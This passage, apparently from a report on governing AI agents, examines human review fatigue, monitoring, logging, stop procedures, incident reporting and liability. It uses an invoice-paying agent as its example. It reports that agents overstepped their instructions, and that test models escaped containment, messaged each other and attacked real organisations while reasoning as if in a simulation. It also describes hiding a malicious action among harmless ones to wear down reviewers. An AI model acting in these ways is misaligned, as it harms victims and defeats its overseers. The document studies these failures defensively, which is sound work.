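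Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases along with an AI system's recommendations. Systematically biased recommendations made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

The most detailed recent figures concern coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. These figures alone don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless.

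Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six commands that the AI reviewer missed.

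These results call for some caution because Anthropic sells the AI reviewer and published them when it made the feature the default. The testers weren't working on their own code and may have cared less than real users, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The gap is probably too large for these details to explain all of it.

In an earlier test, the AI reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the cases it missed, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

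Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers. When they had to approve each action, they blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones. But they saw only 18 requests, written in plain language, and more than a third of those were overreaching. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command among many ordinary ones. The invoice clerk's job is closer to that of Anthropic's testers, because only one large payment in 200 is wrong.

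People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. Some rejections surely reflect a change of mind rather than an error the user found. Even so, the difference supports asking the clerk about 20 whole payments rather than every step the agent takes to prepare them.

Some users give up on approving requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, typically to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, the request didn't include enough information for the user to judge it. A few reports fell into both groups.

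Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what fatigue does to safety. The model assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity C and then gets steadily worse. At review number n, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 50 makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, but catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 60th and 20% from the 90th onwards. Turan ran this reviewer on 125 actions chosen to be hard to judge. When the system sent all of them for review, 39% of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent only the riskiest 72%, 22% of the dangerous actions got through.

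This result follows from the assumed curve, which Turan acknowledges nobody has fitted to real reviewers. Anthropic's testers got worse as their sessions went on, but they were poor reviewers from the start. The safest number of reviews for a real clerk is therefore unknown, though it is probably lower than 1,000 a day.

Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of the harmless actions for review, an attack that uses 50 harmless actions succeeds 40% of the time. If it sends only 26%, the attack doesn't start to work until the attacker uses about 100. A fraudster could try the same thing by sending dozens of odd but genuine-looking invoices before the forged one.

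### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them, and not only through fatigue.

They argue that users of an agent have to pursue their own goals while checking a fast stream of plans, tool calls and results. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting fluent text or assuming that code is right because it passed its tests. The agent also does the work that used to keep their skills fresh, so experienced staff get rusty and new staff may never learn the task well enough to judge how well the agent does it.

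Poor oversight may affect the agents themselves. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users approve of what they do. If a tired overseer approves a confident summary without checking it, and developers count that approval as a success, training can favour summaries that are easy to approve over ones that help people find mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

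Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. This is partly right, and several of the proposals for keeping human control effective are improvements to software. But explanations can be wrong, and evaluating them takes skills that people are losing. Software also can't make up for a working day that is too long or a clerk who doesn't know the job.

The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such AI, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. Training on users' preferences won't necessarily produce such systems, because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less careful.

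The replies to the second and third objections are fairly strong. The reply to the first is weaker, because the evidence for fatigue is better than the evidence for lost skill. Anthropic's testers got worse within one session, which a break might fix. For lasting effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, users' own reports, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and they call for further research. Measurements of people who have overseen agents for months would be more conclusive.

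In Anthropic's results, an AI reviewer caught 89% of dangerous commands and people caught 14%. This suggests a different objection, that the company handling the invoices might do better to take people out of routine review and not worry about their skills. That makes sense for small invoices, but someone still has to decide the cases the AI reviewer escalates and find out what it misses, and that person needs to know how to check an invoice.

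### Keeping clerks alert and skilled

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies from research on automation, psychology and software design. Much of that research concerns other kinds of work, so the figures below are guesses that the invoice company would have to test. The figures are based on a labour cost of €40 an hour.

The clerk can record a view before seeing the agent's proposal. The screen shows the invoice, the order and the delivery record, and the clerk enters "pay", "don't pay" or "unsure". This prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It also records how often the clerk and the agent disagree. If this step adds two minutes to each of the 20 large invoices, it costs about €27 a day. Wrong large payments average €750 a day, so the step pays for itself if it raises the share of errors the clerk catches by about four percentage points.

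The company can also plant errors to test whether the clerk is paying attention, since real errors among the large payments are too rare to show this. One planted error a day costs about €4 in review time, plus the work of making it realistic, and gives the clerk a regular reason to look closely. The bank connection must block payment of a planted invoice even if the clerk approves it.

Measuring the clerk's catch rate reliably with planted errors takes time. If the clerk catches 18 of 20 in a month, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. After five months and 90 catches out of 100, the range narrows to about 82% to 95%. A single miss therefore means little, but several in a week would justify a break, a change of task or more training.

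Rotation takes little extra effort here because the company needs more than one clerk anyway. The large payments, the random sample and the invoices with suppliers' notes together take nine and a half hours a day, so two clerks can share the work and swap tasks at midday. The main extra work is training both clerks in every task.

Separating roles means nobody approves a payment they benefit from. The buyer who ordered the goods shouldn't approve the invoice, and neither should the manager whose bonus depends on the agent's success. A small company may not have enough people for this, but it could at least stop judging the approving clerk by the number of payments made.

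To keep their skills, clerks need to practise without the agent. Each clerk could process 20 invoices a week by hand, with the agent's results hidden. At three minutes each, this costs €40 per clerk per week. The practice also shows how many errors clerks make without the agent's help.

The company will be tempted to measure its clerks in more detail. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether a reviewer disagrees with the agent less often over time, and whether the reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise. The company could use these signs to notice a problem before it leads to a bad payment.

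They also amount to workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. A manager could use the data in pay reviews, and clerks who know they are being timed will change their behaviour without necessarily checking better. A clerk who must spend six minutes on each invoice can open it and do something else until the time is up. Planted errors raise some of the same concerns, but they measure whether the clerk finds errors. The company should tell clerks what it records, use the results only to adjust breaks, training and workload, and delete individual data after a few months.

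Clerks may dislike some of these checks even without the surveillance. Early evidence suggests that people prefer systems that let them rely on the machine over systems that make them think first. The company should therefore reserve the most demanding checks for large payments.

### What reviewing invoices is worth

If clerks spend two minutes on every invoice and catch 60% of the errors, they prevent €1,479 of the €2,465 in wrong payments each day. The work takes 33 hours and costs €1,333, so the company gains €146 a day.

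If they review only the 20 large invoices but spend six minutes on each, they might catch 90% of the errors. This prevents €675 of the €750 in wrong large payments and costs €80, so the company gains €595 a day, about four times as much for a small fraction of the work.

Spending two minutes reviewing each small invoice costs €1,307 a day but prevents only €1,029 in wrong payments. When clerks review every invoice, this loss reduces the savings from reviewing the large ones.

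The ranking depends on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one of them.

| Assumption | Daily gain from reviewing every invoice | Daily gain from reviewing the 20 large ones |
|---|---|---|
| As above | €146 | €595 |
| The agent gets 1% of payments wrong instead of 0.5% | €1,625 | €1,270 |
| Clerks cost €25 an hour | €646 | €625 |
| 70% of the misdirected money comes back without a review | −€890 | €123 |
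| Clerks catch 13.6% of errors, as in Anthropic's experiment | −€998 | €22 |

Reviewing everything is the better plan if the agent makes many errors or labour is cheap. The two plans come out equal at an error rate of about 0.8%, so full review could make sense early in the agent's deployment or after a bad update. But full review loses money once more than about 10% of the wrongly paid money would be recovered anyway, and the release plan already requires a recovery rate of 70% on small payments.

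The 60% catch rate is also optimistic, because five clerks would each have to review 200 invoices a day. With a capacity of 50 reviews, Turan's formula gives an average catch rate of 48%, at which the company would lose about €155 a day. Reviewing everything saves money only if the clerks catch more than 54% of the errors, whereas reviewing the large invoices saves money if the clerk catches more than 11%.

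These figures leave out the cost of annoyed suppliers and late payments. They also treat ten errors of €750 as equal to one of €7,500. A single large loss may be harder to absorb, and counting that would favour the large invoices even more. The random sample of 100 small payments costs an additional €200 a day.

An AI reviewer might be worth using on the small invoices. If it caught 60% of the errors at five cents per invoice, it would prevent €1,029 in wrong payments a day at a cost of €49. False alarms would add to the cost, because a clerk has to look at each one. The first stage of Anthropic's reviewer flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding a slower second stage reduced this to 0.4%. At those rates, 980 small invoices a day would produce about 83 false alarms with the first stage alone and about four with both. At three minutes per alarm, the clerk's time would cost about €167 a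 day with one stage and €8 with two. The company should test the AI reviewer with planted errors too, in case it misreads the same invoices as the agent.

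## Keeping records, stopping the system and handling incidents

Clerks and AI reviewers will both miss some wrong payments. When the company learns of one, it has to work out what the agent did, stop the error from happening again and tell the people affected. It can only do this well if it was already keeping good records.

### What a log entry contains

A good log entry contains enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the agent to reconstruct an action without asking anyone. The table shows an invented entry for a €7,500 payment.

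| Field | Example | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Invoice agent, payer; owner: head of accounts payable | Which agent acted and who answers for it |
| Authority | Permission for one payment of €7,500 to supplier 4417, valid from 09:14 to 09:19 | Whether the agent was allowed to do this |
| Input | The reader's form, the order, the delivery record and a copy of the invoice | What information the agent had |
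| Model version | Exact versions of the model, its instructions and the surrounding software | Whether a recent change could explain an error |
| Tool call | The full request to the bank connection | What the agent tried to do |
| Result | Accepted; payment leaves tomorrow; bank reference | What actually happened |
| Approver | Clerk 12, after five minutes, with a copy of the screen | Who agreed, and what that person saw |
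| Time | Approval 09:13, request 09:14, reply 09:14, all from one shared clock | The order of events |

The log should include refused requests, because a refusal followed by an altered request can be the first sign of cheating. It should also record pauses, restarts and changes to the limits.

The company can't fill gaps in the log later by running the same invoice through the agent again. Agents often give different results on the same task, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by then.

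The company also can't establish what happened by asking the agent. As in the PocketOS deletion, an agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence, and even an honest explanation can be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that attacked real systems during a security test while treating them in its written reasoning as part of a simulation. A faithful summary of that reasoning would have described a harmless exercise. The company should keep the agent's reasoning as a clue to causes, but rely on the bank connection's record for what happened.

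### Protecting the log, and deleting it

Keeping the log outside the agent's reach protects it from the agent, but not from an employee with something to hide. A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a different one. The fingerprint of entry n also covers the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

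If somebody edits entry 300, its fingerprint changes and no longer fits the one for entry 301. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the company should send the latest one to an outsider, such as its auditor, every evening. The chain can't reveal a payment that nobody logged, so the company also has to compare the log with its bank statements.

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. A company that keeps them for less time can miss a problem altogether. Anthropic found its three incidents in late July 2026, and the earliest dated from April, so a company that deleted such records after 30 days would have missed it. Accounting law usually requires companies to keep payment records for several years.

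But the log also contains the names of clerks and of suppliers' staff, and data protection law doesn't allow the company to keep personal data longer than it needs to. Deleting a name from a hash chain would break the chain. The company can avoid this by storing personal details in a separate file and putting only their fingerprints in the chain. It should mix a random number into each fingerprint and delete that number along with the details, because otherwise somebody could test guessed names against the fingerprint. The company shouldn't log passwords or working tokens, because anyone who could read the log could use them.

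### Ways to stop an agent

A stop button can do several different things, and the protocol should specify which.

| Action | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent starts nothing new but keeps its place | Payments already at the bank still leave, unless the pause also holds the queue |
| Revoke access | The identity service issues no more tokens, and the bank connection refuses existing ones | The agent keeps running and may look for another route |
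| Shut down | The program ends | Half-finished work stays half-finished, and anything held only in memory disappears |
| Roll back | IT restores an earlier version of the software or data | Money already sent doesn't come back, and the earlier version may have its own faults |
| Move to a safe state | The system follows a planned sequence that ends where waiting does little harm | The sequence takes time, and the faulty part may be the one that has to carry it out |

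Stopping abruptly can itself cause harm. A driverless car that stops in the fast lane risks a collision, so it has to pull over first. If the steering software is faulty, the car needs a separate, simpler system to pull it over.

Shutting down an AI agent partway through an office task can also cause harm. Suppose an airline's AI agent moves a passenger to another flight by cancelling the old seat and then booking a new one. If someone shuts the agent down between the two steps, the passenger has no seat. A database can prevent this by treating both steps as one transaction, so that either both take effect or neither does. Steps in different companies' systems seldom share a transaction, so the designer should put them in an order that makes an interruption less harmful. If the agent books the new seat first, the passenger at worst briefly holds two seats.

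The invoice agent is in a safe state when no new payments start, the bank is holding queued payments, and a clerk has a list of the held bills by due date. The company should normally pause the agent and revoke its access first. It can shut the program down after IT has copied the contents of its memory.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty trading software that it did not stop in time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in an order, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

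According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new software on only seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched that function on. Knight had also moved the counter the old function used to detect when an order was complete, and had not tested the function since. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

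Knight had warnings before the market opened, when its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old function in an error message. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders and did not appear on the monitoring screen.

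Knight also had no procedure for such an incident. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there too. If they had disconnected the system from the market first, this mistake would not have led to any orders.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so even a ten-minute response would have been very expensive. Automated traders therefore need limits that act before an order leaves. The SEC had adopted a rule on this, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010, and it still applies. Brokers with direct market access must have controls that block:

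- orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the firm as a whole
- orders with an erroneous price or size
- orders that appear to be duplicates

They must also describe these controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, which the SEC found insufficient. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

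The SEC derived a duty for brokers to be able to stop their systems from Rule 15c3-5's general requirement for adequate controls. It found that Knight Capital's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, reads the order to mean that brokers should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

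The invoice agent's daily cap of €600,000 works like a trader's capital limit. The company could also limit the agent's speed. It normally schedules about 125 payments an hour over an eight-hour day, so the bank connection might pause it automatically at 250 an hour.

### The testing incidents of summer 2026

AI companies test how well their models can break into computers, normally in environments with no route to outside systems. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that models had got out of such tests and into other organisations' systems. Most of the account below comes from the companies, which have an interest in how the public sees these events.

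OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on 11 and 12 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this behaviour was. They closed the known gaps, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. As at Knight, warning signs were available but didn't lead the people in charge to stop.

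Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published a notice on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines, informed the police and advised users to replace their access tokens. It used AI tools to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours rather than days. Safeguards in the first commercial models it tried blocked the analysis because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. Other companies would benefit from choosing and testing such a model before they need it.

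OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The company linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. OpenAI already had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company later found that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

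A week after the first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. Early notice followed by corrections is usually better than waiting for a complete picture before warning anyone, because the delay leaves victims exposed.

Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs for incidents on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, each at a different organisation. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company, the test environment had internet access that neither company knew about.

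Before these incidents, Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of test records after the tests were over. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that now blocks an attempted escape before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must check before every test that the environment is sealed, and must tell the model what it may not touch.

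Meta disclosed a similar case in August. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) responded with a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. There is a good argument for disclosure obligations, since victims who don't detect a breach depend on the developer to tell them.

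### Who may stop the agent, and how fast

OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The invoice company has a similar rule but gives the duty clerk only ten minutes.

Stopping an AI system should be easier than restarting it. Anyone in accounts payable or IT security can pause the invoice agent, and so can the monitoring program. A mistaken pause does little harm if the agent restarts the same day. The finance manager and IT security must both approve a restart, and they must either know what caused the problem or exclude the payments it could affect.

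The right time limit depends on how quickly the damage grows. If the agent sent instant payments at its normal rate, about €10,000 would leave in ten minutes and €31,000 in 30. But a malfunctioning agent could send payments faster and reach the €600,000 cap within minutes, so the company needs automatic limits as well as an attentive clerk.

The company should rehearse stopping the agent, since a button that worked last year may not work after a change to the bank's software. Twelve successful monthly rehearsals would only rule out a failure rate above about 22%, by the same calculation as for error-free test invoices. The company can also test the software part automatically every working night, and a year without a failure would rule out a rate above about 1.2%. The monthly rehearsals can then focus on how staff respond. Some should take place without notice, and some while the duty clerk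 is away. A rehearsal passes if somebody pauses the agent within ten minutes, no test payment goes out afterwards, and a clerk has the list of urgent bills within an hour.

### Reporting serious incidents under EU law

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities within set deadlines. These are incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

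The provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also sets outer limits, which run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several member states
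- ten days if somebody has died
- 15 days in other cases

A provider that doesn't have all the facts in time can send an incomplete report first. Reports normally go to the national market surveillance authority. If the same company made both the general-purpose model and the system, reports mostly go to the EU's AI Office instead.

Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but it will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems start to apply.

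Deployers must inform the provider of an incident immediately, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. Deployers therefore need an emergency contact at the provider before an incident occurs.

The provider must not change the system in a way that could affect an investigation of the causes until it has told the authorities. The draft guidance gives software updates and changes to log files as examples. This is another reason to pause first, since a pause imposed from outside the agent leaves the evidence intact, while a rollback may destroy it.

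Like Article 14 on human oversight, Article 73 probably doesn't cover the invoice agent. The draft guidance also describes serious harm to property as damage that makes it unusable, which doesn't fit stolen money very well. Other laws may still apply. The General Data Protection Regulation generally gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. The NIS2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law for important sectors, requires an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice.

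### The agent pays 40 false invoices

Suppose the company has a standing order with a firm that repairs its forklifts. Over ten working days, the firm sends 40 invoices of €900 each for repairs it never made. Repairs leave no delivery record, so the software compares each invoice only with the standing order, and all 40 pass. None reaches the €2,000 at which a clerk must approve a payment. At ten one morning, the clerk who checks the random sample notices an invoice for repairing a forklift that the company sold last year.

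| Deadline after discovery | Action | Who | What happens in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Pause the agent and hold the queue | Duty clerk | The bank holds the next morning's payments, including four more false ones worth €3,600 |
| 1 hour | Name someone to lead the response; copy the evidence | Finance manager; IT security | IT copies the logs, settings and supplier file to storage that nobody can edit |
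| 3 hours | Find every affected payment | IT security and a clerk | The log shows 40 payments worth €36,000 under one standing order, and no change of model or limits |
| 5 hours | Try to recover the money; decide on a restart | Finance manager and IT security | The bank requests the money back; the agent restarts, but invoices without a delivery record go to a clerk |
| 24 hours | Inform outsiders; decide which legal reports are due | Company lawyer | The lawyer informs the police and the agent's provider, and finds no sign of a data breach |
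| 10 working days | Report on the causes and test the repair | Head of accounts payable | The employee who ordered a repair must now confirm it before the agent pays |

The agent restarts at 3 p.m., so the genuine payments can still go out the next morning. The company should copy the evidence and contact the bank before confronting the repair firm, since a warning would give the firm time to move the money.

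Without a record of the model version in the log, IT might have blamed a recent update and needlessly rolled it back. The agent followed its rules. The mistake was in the hazard analysis, which required the warehouse to confirm deliveries and overlooked purchases that never pass through a warehouse.

The random sample had probably included about four of the false invoices before a clerk noticed one. The report should include this without blaming the clerks, who could check the invoices only against the standing order. Clerks who expect punishment are less likely to report the next mistake.

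The company also has to look for the same weakness in payments unrelated to forklifts. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in live trading. It fixed that fault without checking whether other systems could send erroneous orders, and the SEC criticised it for this after the much larger loss that came later. The invoice company should search its log for other payments that nobody independently confirms, such as those for cleaning, consulting and software subscriptions. It should then plant false invoices of each type to check that the new rule stops them.

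## Who is liable when the system causes harm

The company may never get its €36,000 back from the repair firm that sent the false invoices. Liability law determines whether the company can claim the money from someone else, such as the agent's provider, and what it owes suppliers and customers when its agent harms them. The agent itself can't pay, because it owns nothing and courts don't treat it as a person.

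### What a claimant must prove

Suppose the company owes a supplier €7,500 and the agent sends the money to a stranger's account. The supplier has the easiest claim, because it delivered the goods and paying somebody else normally doesn't settle the debt. It doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, or even know that an AI agent was involved.

The company can then try to recover the money from the stranger, who had no right to it. If the stranger has disappeared, the company has to show that another party is responsible for its loss. The table gives the main legal routes in simplified form, since the details differ between countries.

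| Route | What the claimant must prove | Where autonomy makes proof hard | The €7,500 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A promise, a breach and a resulting loss; usually not carelessness | The provider may have promised access to software, not correct payments | The supplier can claim from the company. The company can claim from the provider only if the agent fell short of what the contract promises |
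| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and foreseeable harm that the failure caused | Nobody may have been able to predict the error or say which precaution would have prevented it | The company might show that the provider ignored a known fault, but many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses |
| Product liability | A defect, a kind of damage that the law covers, and a causal link; not carelessness | The agent may handle the same invoice correctly the next time | Not available under EU law, because the company lost only money |
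| Agency | That someone acted for the company with its real or apparent authority | Software can't be an agent in the legal sense, so courts look at what the company let it do | Matters more if the agent orders goods and the company refuses to pay for them |

Agency law was made for people who act on behalf of others. Courts generally treat software as a tool of whoever uses it, so the user is bound by the deals it makes. It is harder to decide what a machine "knew" when it made a deal. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price because of a fault on the exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they were an obvious mistake. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against the exchange after asking what the programmer had known when writing the program. That test works for a program with fixed rules but less well for a language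 model, whose developer has no particular trade in mind.

In negligence, autonomy complicates foreseeability most. Courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. A company that has measured an error rate of 0.5% has clearly foreseen wrong payments, even if nobody could have predicted that the agent would misread one particular invoice. Test results can therefore count against a company that ignores them, but a court may also treat a failure to test as careless.

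American courts often use the Learned Hand formula, named after the judge who proposed it, to decide whether a precaution was reasonable. A party that fails to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a provider learns that its agent pays some credit notes as if they were bills. The fault is expected to cost its 200 customers €1,000 each over the next year, and repairing it would cost €50,000. Leaving the fault alone would be negligent because the repair costs less than the expected loss of €200,000.

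Under the Hand formula, a defendant is negligent if the burden of taking a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity. For many AI errors, nobody can estimate these numbers. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* argues that B becomes practically infinite when a hospital asks a doctor to check for a tumour that only the AI system can detect, so the formula would excuse the hospital. This seems too generous, because the hospital could also have tested the system on known cases, limited its use or not bought it. Htin argues more convincingly that when nobody can reconstruct why a model failed, a court may reason from hindsight and conclude from the accident alone that somebody must have been careless.

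Several parties may have contributed to one error. Suppose a new model version reads account names less accurately, the agent provider releases it without testing it, and the company's supplier file contains two firms with nearly the same name. If any one of these had not happened, the agent would have paid the right firm. Courts can hold several parties responsible for one loss, but the claimant has to prove what each of them did, and the model's developer and the agent provider hold most of that evidence.

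### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes this kind of proof easier for some victims. It replaces a product liability law from 1985, and member states must have it in national law by 9 December 2026. After a correction in May 2026, the text covers products that enter the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules. An agent sold in 2025 could still come under the new rules, because a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification is a software update.

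The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) imposes strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not one was careless. It treats software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems and software that customers use through the cloud. The manufacturer is whoever develops the product or sells it under their own name. A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's agent outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a firm that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

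If an AI agent turns off the heating in a private house during a frost and the pipes burst, the owner who claims under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that nobody expected the agent's behaviour, because the directive's preamble makes manufacturers liable for harm from products designed so that they can develop unexpected behaviour.

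The owner also gets help with the evidence. After the owner has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

- the maker fails to disclose that evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

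The second of these includes a product that lacks a log required by law. If the owner has proved a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

Another presumption covers technical complexity. Htin describes it as applying whenever an AI system is too complex for the victim to explain how it caused the harm. The European Union's test in Article 10(4) is stricter. The owner must face excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, and must also show that whichever of these is hard to prove is likely. Temperature records showing that the heating was off for two days, while the owner's settings called for 20 degrees, would probably be enough. The owner wouldn't have to explain how the model works, and the maker could still rebut the presumption.

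When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them, and the companies then divide it among themselves. The maker can't exclude its liability to the victim by contract. It also can't argue that the fault arose after the sale if the cause was an update under its control or the lack of an update needed for safety. But it does have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. AI makers will probably use that defence often. It should help them less with common failures that developers have known about for years, such as making up facts or following instructions hidden in documents.

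### Why the invoice agent's losses fall outside it

The Directive covers death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work; and the loss of data that nobody uses for work. Only natural persons can claim compensation for their own damage, so the invoice company cannot.

Although a self-employed supplier is a natural person, they also could not claim compensation under these rules if the agent paid the wrong account. The preamble states that "pure economic loss", meaning a loss of money without injury or damage to property, does not by itself trigger liability. The supplier could still claim payment of the unpaid bill.

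Most incidents with office agents would have the same result. PocketOS, for example, is a company, and it lost business data when a coding agent deleted its live database. A freelancer who loses a folder of family photos and client files can't claim for any file used even partly for work, but could claim for a laptop used for both work and personal purposes if a defective product destroyed it. The European Union says the narrower rule on data is meant to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits.

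ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers on 13 October that they would bear the resulting financial losses if they gave an agent their login details. Courts may not always agree with the bank.

The Directive does not affect other claims under national law. The invoice company can still sue for breach of contract or, where national law allows, negligence, but it cannot rely on the Directive's presumptions.

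### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission once planned to help with those claims. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, concerned harm caused by fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. Both companies and individuals could have used it to claim for any loss that national law recognised. The invoice company would probably have gained little, because its agent isn't high-risk. A court would have presumed causation only if the company had first shown fault and the causal link was excessively difficult to prove.

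The Commission withdrew the proposed AI liability directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger, who has to pay for the damage. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

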